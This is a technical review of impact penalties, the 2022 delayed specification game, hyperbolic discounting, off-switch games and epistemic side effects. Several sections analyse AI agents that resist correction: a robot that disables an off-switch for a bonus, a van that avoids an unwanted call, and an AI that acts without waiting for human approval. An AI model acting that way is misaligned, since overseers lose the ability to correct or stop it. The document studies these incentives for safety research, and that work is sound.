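A designer may not know p, only that it stays the same throughout. Suppose every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of i silent steps is then the average of (1 − p)^i over all values of p:

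P(T > i) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^i dp = 1/(i + 1)

The probability of a correction at step i is the difference between successive values of P(T > i), which is 1/i − 1/(i + 1) = 1/(i(i + 1)). Dividing it by P(T > i) gives a penalty weight of 1/i. The weight falls from 1 at the first step to 0.5 at the second and 0.1 at the tenth, because each step without a correction is evidence that p is small.

For the van, being in A at step i earns 0.5 − 4/i, which is negative before step 8, zero at step 8 and positive afterwards, so the van should stay at the fork through step 7 and be in a town from step 9 onwards. The optimal policy is no longer stationary, even though the true p never changes.

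The factor 1/(i + 1) is a case of hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay t has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. Economists and psychologists use this formula to describe how people and animals value delayed rewards. *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) connects it to uncertainty about risk. If a delayed reward may be lost at a known constant rate, called the hazard rate, one should discount it exponentially. Someone who is unsure of the hazard rate should average the exponential discount factor over the possible rates. If those rates are exponentially distributed with mean k, the average is 1/(1 + kt).

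Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) brought this result into reinforcement learning in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, showing that averaging γ^t over all discount rates from 0 to 1 gives 1/(1 + t). Substituting γ = 1 − p turns this average into the integral for p, so a uniform p corresponds to Sozou's formula with k = 1.

A uniform distribution is a strange belief for most designers, since it gives the correction a one-in-two chance of arriving at the first step and makes the average correction time infinite. A smaller k expresses a belief that corrections are rarer. The survival factor becomes 1/(1 + ki), and the same division gives a penalty weight of

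k / (1 + k(i − 1))

At k = 0.05 the weight starts at 0.05 and takes twenty steps to fall to half of that.

Sozou and Fedus et al. study hazards that destroy the reward, such as the agent's death, so their formulas have no term corresponding to V*_D. In the delayed specification game, the hyperbolic factor applies only to the mean reward. The event that ends the prefix is valuable in itself, and a high hazard gives the agent a reason to prepare for that event as well as to hurry.

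Fedus and colleagues tested how much the form of discounting matters. In their Pathworld environment, the agent chooses once among several paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. The agent has an unknown risk of dying at each step. When its assumed distribution of risks was correct, an agent with hyperbolic discounting estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002. Every agent with a single discount rate had an error of at least 0.566, although one with γ = 0.975 still chose the right path. When the true risks came from a uniform distribution, the errors were 0.235 for hyperbolic discounting and 0.266 for γ = 0.975. On 19 Atari games, acting on hyperbolic values was not significantly better than acting on exponential ones. So a single well-chosen p may be good enough for many decisions, even when it misrepresents the designer's uncertainty.

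Hyperbolic discounting can lead people to reverse their plans. Those who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days may take the $100 when day 30 arrives. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that a discounting scheme avoids such reversals exactly when the weights an agent uses later are a constant multiple of the weights it originally gave to the same dates. An agent that updates its estimate of p meets this condition. After k silent steps, the probability of silence through step t is (k + 1)/(t + 1), which is k + 1 times the original 1/(t + 1). The probability of a correction at each later step grows by the same factor, so the van carries out its original plan.

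A van that restarts the formula at every step, without taking the silence so far into account, keeps postponing its departure. At step 0 it plans to leave in about eight steps. At step 5 it again plans to leave in about eight steps, and it never leaves unless the call comes. Lattimore and Hutter describe a similar flaw in an agent that looks only two steps ahead. At each step it plans to collect its reward at the next one, then finds a slightly better reward a step later, so it never collects any. Pathworld cannot reveal this problem because its agent makes only one decision.

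Dasgupta and Maskin argue in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that Sozou's model can't explain why people grow impatient as a reward gets close. In their example, a blackbird waits for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows might arrive and eat them. If the bird doesn't know how often crows come, each hour without crows lowers its estimate of the risk, so it becomes more patient. For the van with a uniform p, the discount rate between successive steps is γi/(i + 1), which rises from 0.45 at the first step to 0.8 at the eighth and approaches 0.9. As the van's estimate of p falls, it becomes more patient about ordinary reward and less careful about its options.

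The expected return under an unknown p is an average of returns with different discount rates, one rate (1 − p)γ for each value of p. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves under a few axioms of rational choice that one cannot in general combine objectives with different discount rates into a single reward that depends only on the current state and action. The weights of the objectives have to change with the history. This suggests that choosing a different reward would not, in general, restore a stationary policy without a step counter.

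Pitis gives the example of a person who values both play, with a discount rate of 0.5, and work, with a rate of 0.9. Playing today and working every day after that has a value of 3.2, but someone who starts each day with the same weights plays every day, for a value of 1. Pitis solves this by multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount rate after every step. Bayes' rule does the same when p is unknown. After each silent step, it multiplies the probability of each candidate p by 1 − p, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number of silent steps determines all of these weights, so counting those steps is enough to make the van's problem an MDP again.

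## What the 2022 guarantee does not cover

Proposition 3.3 resembles an impact penalty, but it does not support two features of the penalties that researchers had tested by 2022. Those penalties depend on a carefully chosen baseline, and they either ignore gains in ability or penalize them. The proposition also assumes that the designer has the right distribution D, that the human always announces the true objective, that the agent has no influence on when the announcement comes, and that the agent acts optimally.

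### Why any baseline will do

The baseline enters the proposition only through a sum that Turner and colleagues subtract from the agent's total, with g = (1 − p)γ:

p · Σ_{i≥0} g^i E[V*_D(s_i^∅, γ)]

Since the agent's choices do not affect this sum, the proposition holds for any baseline policy, including one that smashes everything in the room.

For the delivery van at p = 0.2, a baseline that waits at the fork gives a reward per step of 0 at the fork and −0.5 in town A. A baseline that drives to A at once gives 1 at the fork and 0.5 in A. Changing the baseline raises both rewards by 1, so waiting is still better by 0.5.

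In the gridworlds, by contrast, the baseline decided whether an agent took the sushi off the conveyor belt. It mattered there because the penalties counted only losses, or counted gains and losses alike. Suppose the owner is equally likely to want the dish left on the belt or eaten, and the right outcome is worth 1 per step. At γ = 0.9, a dish on the belt has a value of 10 under the first objective and 9 under the second, since the agent can let someone eat it at any time. Once someone has eaten it, the values are 0 and 10. The average deviations per step are:

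| What the penalty counts | Inaction baseline: agent keeps the dish | Inaction baseline: person eats it | Starting-state baseline: agent keeps the dish | Starting-state baseline: person eats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net loss, as in Proposition 3.3 | −4.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Losses only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Any change | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

If the penalty counts the net loss, keeping the dish is better by 4.5 under either baseline. With the other two penalties, the agent has a reason to leave the dish alone under the inaction baseline but to take it under the starting-state baseline.

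An agent that follows the 2022 formula therefore takes the dish whatever the baseline. This is right given this D, because the owner may well want the dish untouched. A designer who expects people to want their food has to include that expectation in D. At p = 0.2, the agent lets the person eat if the probability that the owner wants the dish left on the belt is below about 26%.

Some of Turner's own ideas for baselines only make sense with an absolute value. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, he described a baseline in which the agent presses a button to have its engineers inspect its plan, and then does nothing for a month or two. If the engineers disliked the plan, they would shut the agent down, leaving it with almost no abilities in the baseline. Carrying out the plan anyway would then count as a large gain in ability. AUP would penalise that gain, but under Proposition 3.3 it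 would be a bonus.

### Gains in ability earn a bonus

Suppose a cleaning robot stands in a hall with four rooms, three of them locked. Its owner will want it to work in one of the rooms, each equally likely, and it will earn a reward of 1 for each step it spends in that room. A visitor has left out a key to all the rooms and is about to take it away. At γ = 0.9, the robot's average optimal value in the hall is 9/4 = 2.25 without the key and 9 with it. The table compares this gain of 6.75 with the reverse case, in which a robot that already holds the key drops it down a drain. The penalty weight is 0.25, which corresponds to p = 0.2.

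| What the penalty counts | Robot takes the visitor's key | Robot drops its own key down a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss, as in Proposition 3.3 | +1.69 per step | −1.69 per step |
| Losses only | 0 | −1.69 per step |
| Any change, as in AUP | −1.69 per step | −1.69 per step |

Before the correction, the robot can earn an average of only 0.25 per step by working in the unlocked room, so the bonus for the key is nearly seven times as large. Unless D contains objectives under which the visitor should keep the key, no term in the formula counts against taking it.

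Naiff and Goel say one advantage of AUP is that it discourages the agent from amassing power or improving itself. The 2022 formula gives the opposite incentive. This matters most for the off-switch. If a guard is about to switch the robot off, the baseline robot soon has an average optimal value of 0 under objectives that require it to be running. A robot that disables the switch keeps its value and collects a bonus at every step. AUP agents left the switch alone in the gridworlds because AUP penalises gains, and the theorem does not justify that penalty.

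Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent that increases its own power may prevent people who share its environment from correcting it, so that it can keep pursuing its present objective. It may also move too far away for them to reach easily. Neither can happen in Turner and colleagues' model, where the correction arrives on schedule whatever the agent does.

Even where gains are small, AUP with the theoretical weight p/(1 − p) can choose differently from the optimal policy. When the van drives to A, its optimal value rises from 9 to 10 under one objective and falls from 9 to 0 under the other. The average net loss is 4, but AUP takes absolute values before averaging and gets 5. With this weight and a baseline that waits, the AUP van would wait whenever p is above 1/11. It should wait only when p is above 1/9, so at p = 0.1 it waits when it should commit.

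Turner and colleagues say they have not derived any existing method as a solution to their POMDP. They think the proposition helps explain the penalty weight, but they call choosing a baseline, and deciding whether to count losses or all changes, "more of an art than a science". They leave it to future research to find conditions under which AUP solves the game, or to change AUP so that it does.

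### An experiment without absolute values

An appendix to the 2022 paper reports a test of what the absolute value contributes. Turner and colleagues removed it from AUP and trained an agent in Options and Damage on the reward

R_env(s, a) − (λ/|𝓡|) Σ_i (Q*_i(s, a) − Q*_i(s, ∅))

R_env is the reward for being at the goal, and 𝓡 is the set of auxiliary functions. The agent learned the same prefix policies as the AUP agent, so it had the same delayed specification scores.

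The sign in the printed reward is the reverse of the sign in Proposition 3.3, although AUP and the formula seem to agree in practice. As printed, the formula penalizes the agent for gains in average optimal value and rewards it for losses. The main experiment implies that a crate in the corner lowers this value by about 16 in Options. At the weight of 0.01, the agent would receive a reward of 0.16 for causing that loss, as much as for forty steps at the goal, in an episode of twenty steps. An agent with this reward should push the crate into the corner. The AUP agent did not, so the printed formula may contain an error.

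Even with the sign corrected, the result would provide little evidence about gains. Options and Damage contain no key to take and no switch to disable, so the only large change the agent can make is a loss. In the 2019 experiments, agents penalized only for losses also passed both of these environments, and failed only in the environment with an off-switch.

### If D is wrong

The guarantee holds on average over D, so it depends on D being accurate. Suppose D treats the two towns as equally likely, but A is actually the right one nine times out of ten. At p = 0.2, the van waits at the fork and its expected return is 5.8. If it drove to A at once, its expected return would be 8.1.

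Omitting an objective from D can do more harm than getting a probability wrong. If no objective in D depends on the vase, breaking it doesn't lower the optimal value of any of them, so the loss and the penalty are both 0, however large p is. The original problem was that a designer cannot think of everything a robot might damage. Under the theorem, the designer faces this problem when choosing the distribution instead of when writing the reward function.

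Turner and colleagues acknowledge that D is hard to specify. They regard existing methods as ways of finding prefix policies that work reasonably well whatever D is, but say this needs further theoretical clarification. On AXRP, Filan raised a related problem with random auxiliary goals. People care about the temperature and pressure of the gas in a room, while a random function of the state might depend on the position of every molecule. Turner proposed writing auxiliary goals in the same format as the task reward, which would probably divide the world into objects. This requires much less knowledge than a full list of human preferences, but the designer still has to know which objects matter.

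### If the announcement is wrong

In the model, the announced objective is always the true one. Suppose instead that the caller names the wrong town with probability e, and the van obeys. A van at the fork when the call comes then has an expected value of 9(1 − e) instead of 9, while a van already in A still has 5. Repeating the earlier comparison, waiting is better only if

p > 1/(9 − 18e)

With no errors the threshold is 1/9, as before. If one announcement in five is wrong, the threshold rises to 0.185, and at p = 0.2 waiting stops being worthwhile once the error rate e exceeds 22%. Less reliable announcements are less worth waiting for, so p/(1 − p) overstates the best penalty weight.

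An error also has worse consequences after the announcement than before it, because the penalty applies only in the prefix. Once the agent believes it knows the objective, it pursues that objective without restraint, and the model has no second correction. The repeated game of 2019 would need some penalty in every round.

### Why the agent welcomes correction

Since V*_D is never lower than the optimal value under the mean reward, learning the objective never makes an agent with the right D worse off on average.

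If the van switched off its phone, it would have to choose a town without information, for an expected return of 4.5. With the phone on at p = 0.2, it can wait and expect 5.8, so it would leave the phone on and even give up some reward for a better signal. *The Oversight Game* (2025), drawing on earlier work on off-switches, states the general idea that an agent permits intervention only if it is uncertain about its own utility function and treats the human's action as evidence about it.

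The argument fails if D excludes the truth. If D gives town A a probability of 1, the van expects to learn nothing from the call, so any small benefit, such as saving battery, is reason enough to switch off the phone. If the caller does name B, the formula for updating the van's belief gives no answer, because it divides by the probability of the observation, which is zero.

A van that is certain of A but knows that the caller may say B has a reason to avoid the call. It values going to A at 9 and obeying an order to go to B at 0. If it expects the two orders to be equally likely, a call at the fork is worth 4.5 and a missed call is worth 9. Turner argues in his dissertation that an agent with a fixed objective would very probably resist correction, because most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation. Only the agent's uncertainty prevents this in the 2022 model, and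 that uncertainty has to cover what the human will actually want.

### If the agent can affect the correction

An agent that welcomes correction can still miss it by accident if its reward assumes a constant p. Suppose there is a depot next to the fork, from which the van can reach either town in one step. Waiting there earns 0.1 per step under both objectives, but the depot has no phone reception. A program that uses p = 0.2 everywhere computes

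R′(depot) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 9.1 = 1.9

compared with 1.8 at the fork. The van moves to the depot and waits for a call that never comes. Its return is 0.9, against 5.8 if it had stayed at the fork.

A designer who knows where reception fails can fix this by giving each state its own p. The problem remains an MDP if the agent can see the state and the chance of a call does not depend on the objective. But each step's weight depends on where the agent has been, because some routes make an early correction more likely. The baseline sum is therefore no longer the same for every policy, and subtracting it can change which policy is best.

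On AXRP, Turner agreed that AUP's usefulness depends on people being able to correct the agent, since otherwise it would go on doing "an imperfect thing forever". He thought that some versions of AUP would help people switch an agent off, but that AUP does little against manipulation, and he would not call a capable AUP agent corrigible (open to correction). *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a method for rewriting a goal so that the agent accepts updates, and a proof that the method works for every goal that does not value its own preservation for its own sake.

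### When the human and the AI know different things

In the delayed specification game, the human sees everything the agent sees and also knows the objective. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the human and the AI each have private information. The AI can carry out an action, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off. Both receive the same payoff, so the AI has no hidden goal.

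The first example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the AI has code that works on only one of them. The human knows the version, and the AI knows which code it has. All four combinations are equally likely, and without action the payoff is 0.

| Payoff if the code runs | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
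| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human should approve only on version 2.0, since approving on 1.0 would give an average payoff of −1. The expected payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. In the best pair of policies, the AI runs code for 1.0 without asking, because the worst outcome is a harmless failure, and waits only with code for 2.0. The human still approves only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human because doing so is better for both of them.

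Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other side knows, it can safely decide alone. This fits the 2022 model, in which the human is better informed and the agent has no reason to avoid correction.

Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. A second version of the example has three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. Type A has payoffs of 1, −2 and 3 on the three systems, and type B has payoffs of −5, 3 and 3. If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the AI should always wait, for an expected payoff of 1. If the human sees the full number, the AI should run type A without asking and wait only with type B, for an expected payoff of 4/3. The human can now approve type B on 1.1 and reject it on 1.0, but only if a request from the AI reliably signals type B, so the AI should not ask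 about type A.

Letting the AI send messages does not reliably help either. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which one additional message turns an AI that always waits for the human into one that almost never does. But if the AI can report everything it has observed, there is again an optimal arrangement in which it always waits. Their model shows that shared goals and uncertainty are not enough to make an AI wait. It covers one decision, a rational human and feedback that carries no penalty, so it does not show how often such cases would arise in practice.

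*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) avoids the problem by rewarding deference itself. Its agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms: waiting for the human, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The safety terms outweigh the task, so the agent waits regardless of what it or the human knows. The low-impact term is a version of AUP, which Nayebi includes by design instead of deriving it from the agent's uncertainty. In the file example, this agent would always ask and accept the lower payoff.

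### Optimal policies and trained agents

Theorem 2.9 concerns optimal prefix policies, but a small planning error does limited harm to the guarantee. The return in the prefix MDP is 1 − p times the expected return in the game, plus a constant, so a policy that falls short of the optimum by ε in the MDP falls short by ε/(1 − p) in the game, or 1.25ε at p = 0.2. This shortfall is an average over D, so it may come from a severe loss under one unlikely objective.

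Nayebi proves a bound on the probability of a safety failure in a single decision. The bound is proportional to the planning error plus four times the error in the learned utility. However, the utility error has to be small for every possible course of events, and a network that is accurate on average over its training data may not meet that condition.

Training may also fail to produce an agent that pursues the reward. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues caution that treating reward functions as goals can be misleading. They cite Turner's argument that rewards reinforce whatever computation led to them, especially in training methods that adjust a policy directly. A robot trained with an impact penalty in rooms full of vases might learn to steer around vases without learning to keep options open. In a room full of laptops, it could then be as careless as a robot trained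 without the penalty.

In the paper's appendix, Turner and colleagues acknowledge of their own result that a formal description of the motivation one wants in an agent does not tell anyone how to train an agent to have it. They expect most of the work on low-impact advanced AI to begin with a better understanding of how AI systems generalise. Turner had argued similarly on AXRP a year earlier that one can specify the goal of seeing red forever through a webcam, but a policy trained on that goal might not pursue it.

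### Work since 2022

No published work from 2023 to October 2026 appears to derive AUP as the solution of a delayed specification game. No one seems to have computed the delayed specification score in a large environment or for an agent based on a language model. Researchers still use AUP, but they choose its form and weight by other means.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, penalise only losses, using random auxiliary rewards and the stepwise baseline. In their gridworlds, an agent on its way to a goal can smash vats, some of which have a person trapped inside. In one of these environments, an agent with only the penalty left 99.7% of the vats intact and rescued almost nobody. When Tong and colleagues added a reward for improving the other person's prospects, the agent rescued 99.8% of the people.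 They set the weights of both terms by hand. In the 2022 model, the wish to rescue people would have to be in D, where it would raise the mean reward for smashing an occupied vat.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a penalty like AUP's to language-model agents. They replace the optimal values with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules, and add up the absolute differences between an action's scores and those of a cautious default action. Their method adjusts the penalty weight after every action:

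λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

Here ℓ_t is the observed harm, between 0 and 1, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a full violation raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so nineteen harmless actions cancel the increase from one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that if a large enough weight makes the agent safe, the long-run rate of harm stays at or below α, even when an adversary chooses the situations. In tests on a modified set of code-editing tasks and on games that offer chances to behave unethically, the measured rates of harm were close to the targets.

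This way of setting the weight needs neither D nor p, but someone has to observe the harm soon after each action. The 2022 formula is meant for harm that nobody can recognise until the true objective is known. A controller that learns from violations also has to let some happen, which is acceptable when a programmer can replace the faulty code but much less acceptable when the damage is permanent.

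## When the state of the world is hidden as well

In the delayed specification game, the agent knows exactly what it has changed and lacks only the objective. But if the state of the world is hidden too, a robot that backs into a sofa may not know whether it has knocked over the vase behind it, so the penalty has to depend on what the agent believes about the world.

### The 2022 result with beliefs in place of states

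The extension below follows the proof by Turner and colleagues, but it is a new derivation, not a published result.

Suppose the agent receives observations and keeps a belief b over states. After the announcement, it knows the objective R but still sees only observations. Let V*_R(b, γ) be the highest return it can then expect from belief b, and let V*_D(b, γ) be the average of V*_R(b, γ) over D. The mean reward of a belief is R̄(b) = Σ_s b(s) R̄(s).

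The agent must also learn nothing about R before the announcement. This requires that it sees no rewards, that R is independent of the initial world state, and that neither the state nor R affects when the announcement comes. If owners who love vases are more likely to keep one behind the sofa, finding a vase is evidence about the objective, and the agent needs a joint belief over states and objectives. With independence, the return splits at the correction time as before:

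Expected return = E[ Σ_{i=0}^{T−1} γ^i R̄(b_i) + γ^T V*_D(b_T, γ) ]

The remaining steps only rearrange sums, so they hold for beliefs as well. With a constant p, the best prefix policy maximises

R′(b) = (1 − p) R̄(b) + p V*_D(b, γ)

at the discount rate (1 − p)γ. One can again subtract the value of a baseline, which is now the belief the agent would have had under the baseline policy. The penalty weight is still p/(1 − p).

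A program can't compute V*_D(b, γ) by averaging the values of the states. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes and the agent may open only one. An agent that sees the state can always win, so both states have value 1, as does their average. An agent that gives each box probability 1/2 can expect only 0.5. Averaging over states amounts to assuming that the announcement will reveal the world along with the objective, and an agent that assumes this sees no harm in losing information.

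Turner and colleagues' proof of Theorem 2.9 relies on the MDP being finite to show that an optimal policy exists. This argument doesn't carry over to beliefs, because there are infinitely many of them even when the world has two states. A standard result for discounted problems with finitely many actions and bounded rewards guarantees an optimal policy in this case, and the optimal prefix policy is stationary in the belief. Their statements about γ = 1 rely on a lemma for finite MDPs and would need a separate proof. So would the 2019 theorem that Q-learning converges for attainable utility preservation (AUP), because it assumes a finite table of states.

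The computational advantage is lost too. Finding V*_D(b, γ) means solving a POMDP for every objective, and finding the prefix is then a further problem over beliefs. *How to Explore with Belief* (2024) describes general POMDPs as intractable both to solve and to learn, though researchers have found easier subclasses. In its experiments, which rewarded agents for visiting states evenly, good approximate beliefs worked almost as well as exact ones. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) extends an analysis of fully observed problems to predict that learned policies fall further short of the optimum as observations become less accurate.

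Some theory exists for learning without exact beliefs. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) studies agents that keep a summary of their history and have an extra term in their reward. This term usually encourages exploration or keeps the policy close to an earlier one. It depends on the policy itself, whereas an impact penalty depends on what the agent could attain, so the results don't carry over directly.

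### Looking as a form of impact

With beliefs in place of states, an agent can have an impact without touching anything. Suppose someone briefly lifts the lids of the two boxes. If the agent looks, one guess is worth 1. If it does nothing, the lids close and the guess is worth 0.5. Ignoring the delay, the three forms of penalty treat the look differently:

| What the penalty counts | Deviation for looking |
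|---|---|
| Any change, as in AUP | 0.5 |
| Losses only | 0 |
| Net loss, as in Proposition 3.3 | −0.5, a bonus |

AUP therefore penalises a robot for checking behind the sofa before moving it, although the check may prevent damage. Turner's 2018 version does the same, because it measures attainable utility over histories of observations. Information that arrives whatever the agent does is also in the baseline, so it does not add to the penalty.

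The deviation is much smaller if the agent can look later. After waiting one step, its best plan is to look and guess, which is worth 0.9 at γ = 0.9. Looking now raises this value to 1, a change of 0.1. Most of the penalty for gathering information therefore applies when the chance to gather it is about to disappear.

A penalty on losses alone does not penalize gathering information only if the program averages over the possible observations before checking for a loss. Suppose the agent can win the prize only if it is in the right box, not the left. Averaged over what the agent might see, its expected value is 0.5 whether or not it looks, but once it has looked, the value is either 0 or 1. A penalty computed after each observation counts a loss of 0.5 half the time and ignores the equally frequent gain, so looking has an expected penalty of 0.25. This gives the agent a reason to avoid bad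 news about something it has not affected.

AUP compares action values, which are already expectations over what comes next, so it averages over outcomes before it compares. Relative reachability compares the state the agent has reached with a baseline state. If it were applied directly to beliefs, it would penalise the agent for learning that states are less reachable than it had believed.

### Damage the agent does not notice

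Damage that the agent can't detect enters the penalty only through its beliefs. Take the robot from the earlier vase example, for which the average optimal value is 14.5 with an intact vase and 10 with a broken one. If it backs into the sofa and its model gives a 10% chance that the vase broke, its average optimal value becomes

0.9 × 14.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 14.05

The loss is 0.45 whether or not the vase is broken. At p = 0.2, the penalty is about 0.11 per step, compared with 1.13 for a robot that knows it has broken the vase. Over many such collisions, the penalty is right on average, provided the 10% probability is accurate. If the robot's model contains no vase, the loss is 0 for every choice of p.

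The robot also has no reason to check behind the sofa, because nobody can repair the vase and the best action under either objective is the same whatever is there. If the robot could glue the pieces together, checking would have value.

This limitation already applied in SafeLife, where a pattern outside the agent's window could affect the penalty only to the extent that the visible cells predicted it.

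Hidden states also change what counts as reversible. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) describes a humanoid robot that clears a table by throwing the items over its shoulder. Even if nothing breaks, the robot no longer knows exactly where the items are. Suppose it can fetch an item in two steps if it knows where the item is, and each wrong place it tries adds a step. With ten equally likely places, the item's reachability at γ = 0.9 falls from 0.81 to 0.53. A measure that used the true state would show no loss if the item had landed within two steps of the robot.

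### Rewards that the agent never perceives

The belief version of the theorem gives the best policy for an agent's beliefs, but it does not show how much the agent loses by not seeing the harm. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies this loss directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent perceives its reward at every step or can compute it from what it has observed. Kosoy makes the reward a function of the hidden state, so the agent may never perceive it. For example, someone who donates to a malaria charity usually doesn't see the life the money saves.

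Some problems of this kind are impossible to learn. In Kosoy's first example, the starting state has reward 0.5. One of two actions always leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which, and every state produces the same observation. At γ = 0.9, an agent that has to guess can expect a total discounted reward of 5, while one that knows the right action gets 9.5. The agent can't improve however long it runs, even though no action is irreversible.

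The difference of 4.5 is the agent's regret, its shortfall against a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value given the history, as the belief version of Theorem 2.9 does with R̄(b), leaves every policy's expected return unchanged but can change the measured regret. In the example, the expected reward is 0.5 at every step for the reference agent too, so the measured regret would be zero although the real loss is still 4.5.

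To exclude such cases, Kosoy requires two states to have the same reward if they give the same probabilities of observations under every possible course of action. Kosoy proves that if such a reward function is also continuous and gives a probabilistic mixture of states the weighted average of their rewards, then some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the reward of the state in which it began and is certain to end.

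An experiment can do harm. Kosoy imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to see the metal, but doing so makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the metal's shape. The agent should therefore open the shutter now and then to test its technique, and keep it closed the rest of the time.

The main theorem bounds average regret per step as γ approaches 1, for an agent that sees the state but does not know how the world works. Kosoy gives the example of a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which ball is which, but has to weigh them to learn which metal is heavier. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound shrinks roughly with the cube root of 1 − γ, compared with the square root when the agent perceives its reward. Making 1 − γ a thousand times smaller therefore divides the bound by about 10 instead of about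 32. The bound also grows with the expected length of the experiments. Kosoy left the case of hidden states for later work.

Some side effects are harms that the agent has not observed but could, while others are harms that it could never observe. A robot can learn whether backing into sofas breaks vases behind them if it sometimes drives round to look. If no possible observation depends on a harm, the designer has to build in prior assumptions that lead the agent to avoid it.

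Even for observable harms, the bound leaves out the cases that matter most to an impact measure, because the analysis in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* assumes there are no traps, meaning mistakes from which the agent can never recover. Breaking a vase is a trap if the owner wants it intact, and an experiment that reveals the damage comes too late to prevent it.

Kosoy discusses two ways to allow traps. One is to ask only for the best policy under the agent's prior. This also permits entirely unobservable rewards, but it guarantees nothing in any particular environment, and the policy is intractable to compute. The other is delegative reinforcement learning, in which an external advisor helps the agent avoid the traps the advisor knows about. Kosoy thought it plausible that a guarantee for delegative reinforcement learning could be extended to imperceptible rewards, but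 did not prove one.

### Effects on what other people know

A robot can also harm people by changing what they know. Klassen and colleagues call a change to anyone's knowledge or beliefs an epistemic side effect if the agent's objective did not specify it. If a robot changes someone's password without telling them, they no longer know how to get into their account. If it eats the cake in the fridge, the owner still falsely believes the cake is there.

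Even a true belief can lead to harm. In one of their examples, Bob thinks the mall is closed, and that it would be safe if it were open. In fact it is open, but a pandemic makes it unsafe. If a virtual assistant truthfully tells him it is open, he may go there and get infected.

The penalties in earlier sections miss most of these effects because they measure the agent's own abilities. A robot that moves the dishes to another cupboard knows where they are, so its attainable values hardly change. The delayed specification game excludes such effects because it assumes that the human sees every state. Outside the model, they could make correction less likely, because an owner who doesn't know about the damage has less reason to correct the robot.

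Klassen and colleagues adapt the method of *Be Considerate*, which adds other agents' expected future returns to the agent's reward. In their version, the robot sees everything and acts first, and then a human with limited observations acts. When the robot finishes in state s, it receives an extra reward of

γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s)]

Here α₂ is a weight, and h is what the human has observed. V(h, s) is the return the human will get, averaged over the human policies the robot considers possible. V needs both arguments because the state determines what will happen to the human and the history determines what the human will do.

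This reward also encourages the robot to make people better off than they were. A designer who wants only to prevent harm can cap the term at the value the human had in the initial state, so that it measures only losses.

The test environment for the method is a small kitchen, where the human can't see inside closed cupboards or watch what the robot does. Every action subtracts one point. The robot cooks with utensils from the corner cupboard and dishes from the right-hand one, and has to put everything away somewhere. The table shows how many extra points the human loses because of the robot's behaviour.

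| Situation | Robot ignores the human | Robot assumes the human sees everything | Robot accounts for what the human sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Human needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Human needs the dishes and checks only one cupboard | can't finish the task | 0 | 0 |
| Floor is wet, and a warning sign stands in the robot's way | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| An open cupboard would reveal expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

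A robot that ignores the human puts everything in the corner cupboard because that is fastest. One that assumes the human sees everything puts it all in the right-hand cupboard, which is closer for a person who knows to look there. Only the robot that accounts for the human's observations returns each item to its own cupboard, and it loses four points by doing so. It also goes round the sign instead of knocking it over, and closes the cupboard so that the human doesn't find the food and get sick.

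The last two rows show most clearly why beliefs matter. The floor is equally wet with or without the sign, and the food is equally spoiled whether the cupboard is open or closed. A human who could see everything would be safe in every case, so a robot that assumes the human can see everything takes no precautions.

However, the researchers wrote the possible human policies by hand and gave the robot their values. The results show that the method works when the robot has a suitable model of people, but not that a robot could learn one. Klassen and colleagues say that finding the distribution over human values is an important challenge. They also note that the method penalises a false belief only if it lowers the human's return, although one might object to false beliefs in themselves. Keeping people's beliefs constant would not solve this, because their beliefs should change when the world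 does.

In *Epistemic Side Effects*, a talk on the same work, McIlraith (2023) argues that these effects may be more dangerous than physical ones because nobody can inspect another person's mind. A method that adjusts the penalty weight after each observed harm, like the 2026 method described earlier, would respond to a false belief only once it led to visible damage.

### A shorter horizon for a different reason

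Partial observability can also justify a lower discount rate for a reason unrelated to correction. An agent with little data has an inaccurate model of the world, and the model's errors build up as the agent plans further ahead. Researchers therefore often compute a policy with a lower discount rate than the one they use to evaluate it.

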